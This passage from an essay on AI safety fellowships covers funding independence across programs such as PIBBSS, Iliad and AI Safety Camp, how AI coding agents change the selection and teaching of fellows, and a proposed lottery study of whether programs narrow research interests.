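Suppose a good but unusual agenda has a 30% chance of appealing to any one set of judges. If three centers judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 66% (1 − 0.7³). If all three consult the same advisors, the chance stays at 30%.

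The Volkswagen Foundation came close to testing this in 2024. Its *Open Up* call for proposals in the humanities and social sciences had two separate sets of judges, and the foundation agreed to fund the choices of both. According to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, one set was a traditional panel and the other was the applicants, who reviewed one another's proposals. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding*, found that the two sets made different decisions even though both weighted the criteria similarly and ranked originality first.

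A second set of judges can therefore add variety even if their taste is the same as the first group's, though much of that variety may be accidental. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, concludes from the same experiment that selection for funding is unstable and involves a lot of luck. A funder can get accidental variety more cheaply from a lottery. Separate judges are worth the extra expense mainly when their training or interests differ enough that they value things the first group consistently undervalues.

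Alignment's smaller programs are only partly independent of the larger ones. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship* lists $1,686,290 in grants to PIBBSS from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. PIBBSS and Iliad have run programs together, and both have used the same London office. A large donor's decisions can also affect programs it does not fund. AI Safety Camp depends more on private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but when it asked that fund for a larger grant, part of the explanation for the refusal was that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped supporting a related community.

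Real separation would require a donor to commit money for several years and then stay out of the choice of projects. Each center would also need its own staff, and a small center might have too few people to make progress. In return, a mistake at one center would be less likely to spread to the others.

### What to select and teach when AI agents do the engineering

AI agents now do much of the programming that used to take up a fellow's time, which weakens one argument against recruiting outsiders. A neuroscientist who joined PIBBSS in 2022 might have needed most of the summer to learn to run an experiment on a language model. One who joins now can have an agent build it. Programs still need to teach fellows enough machine learning to notice when an experiment doesn't measure what they intended.

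Some programs have started to rely on this. When a prospective applicant asked in 2026 whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough for Iliad, the organizer replied, "Claude can fill in the rest", with a smiley. Iliad still selects for mathematical strength, presumably because students need it to judge arguments. It also promises more math and less coding than ARENA, a course in alignment engineering.

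Admissions should give less weight to programming speed and more to how applicants choose research questions. MATS's finding that its coding test barely predicted mentors' ratings supports this. But written tests of research taste have become easier to fake, since the applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI on its test scored about as well as its best group. An interviewer could instead give applicants a surprising result and ask what they would do next, then change a detail and ask again.

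Agents also give fellows time to practice choosing problems. If building an experiment takes one week instead of six, a fellow can choose a question, find that it leads nowhere and choose another within one program. Until now, most fellows have had to wait for the extension to do that. Fellows also need to practice checking an agent's work, for instance by predicting the result beforehand and rerunning an important experiment in a different way.

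These tools could also narrow the field. Agents help most with work that has a quick, measurable result, so they may draw even more people into experiments on current models. If fellows at several programs ask the same few AI models what to work on, they may also get similar suggestions even though their mentors disagree. As a simple precaution, programs could have fellows write down their own ideas before they consult a model.

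### A study that a fellowship could run

An alignment fellowship could run the kind of lottery study that is still missing on whether programs narrow research. It might proceed as follows:

1. Every finalist writes a page on the questions they most want to study, the methods they would use and what would change their mind. They also rate their agreement with 20 disputed claims about alignment, and mentors rate the same claims.
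2. Mentors admit their clear favorites. The program then draws lots for the last 30 places among 60 applicants whom the mentors would accept but can't easily rank.
3. Two years after the program, researchers contact all 60, including those who have left the field. They record each person's topics and collaborators and have everyone rate the claims again.
4. People who don't know who won the lottery sort the research into approaches.

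The researchers could measure variety as the chance that two randomly chosen people in a group work on different approaches. If a group divides 50%, 30% and 20% among three approaches, that chance is 62% (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²). If the winners and losers both started at 70%, and two years later the winners had fallen to 62% while the losers had not changed, the program would seem to have narrowed its fellows' interests.

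Each lottery loser's disagreement would be measured against the mentor they would have joined. Suppose winners and losers both start an average of 3 points from their mentors on a 10-point scale. If the winners' gap falls to 2 points and the losers' to 2.7, the program accounts for about 0.7 points of the winners' convergence. The fellows might have moved closer because the mentors were right, so some of the claims should be predictions that can be checked within the two years. If the fellows come to agree with their mentors without predicting any better, they are probably just deferring to them.

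The main difficulty is getting enough people for a study. HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, helped study a New Zealand grant lottery. That study followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, and its results were inconclusive. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the choice of outcome, the number of available people and the chance of detecting an effect all depend on one another. With 30 people in each group, a study would reliably detect only a large effect on disagreement, about 0.7 standard deviations. Six cohorts would provide 180 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Measuring variety would probably take even more people, because variety is a property of a whole group.

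Some lottery losers will join another fellowship, since about a fifth of the people who do one AI safety fellowship also do a second. The researchers should still count them as lottery losers, because moving them to the other group would bring back the selection effect. The comparison would then measure what this particular program adds. The result would apply only to people near the cut-off, and the strongest applicants might be harder to influence.

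A second lottery could test the influence of individual mentors. When two mentors want the same fellow and the fellow likes both equally, the program could assign the fellow by coin toss. If fellows' later research agendas consistently follow those of their assigned mentors, the choice of mentors matters as much as critics fear.

The program would fill the same number of places anyway, so the study would add little cost beyond interviews and some payment to the people who lost the draw. But a fellowship that held its first lottery in 2027 and ran three cohorts a year would not have complete results until about the end of 2030. It could repeat the questions after six months for an early indication, in time to change how it chose the next mentors.
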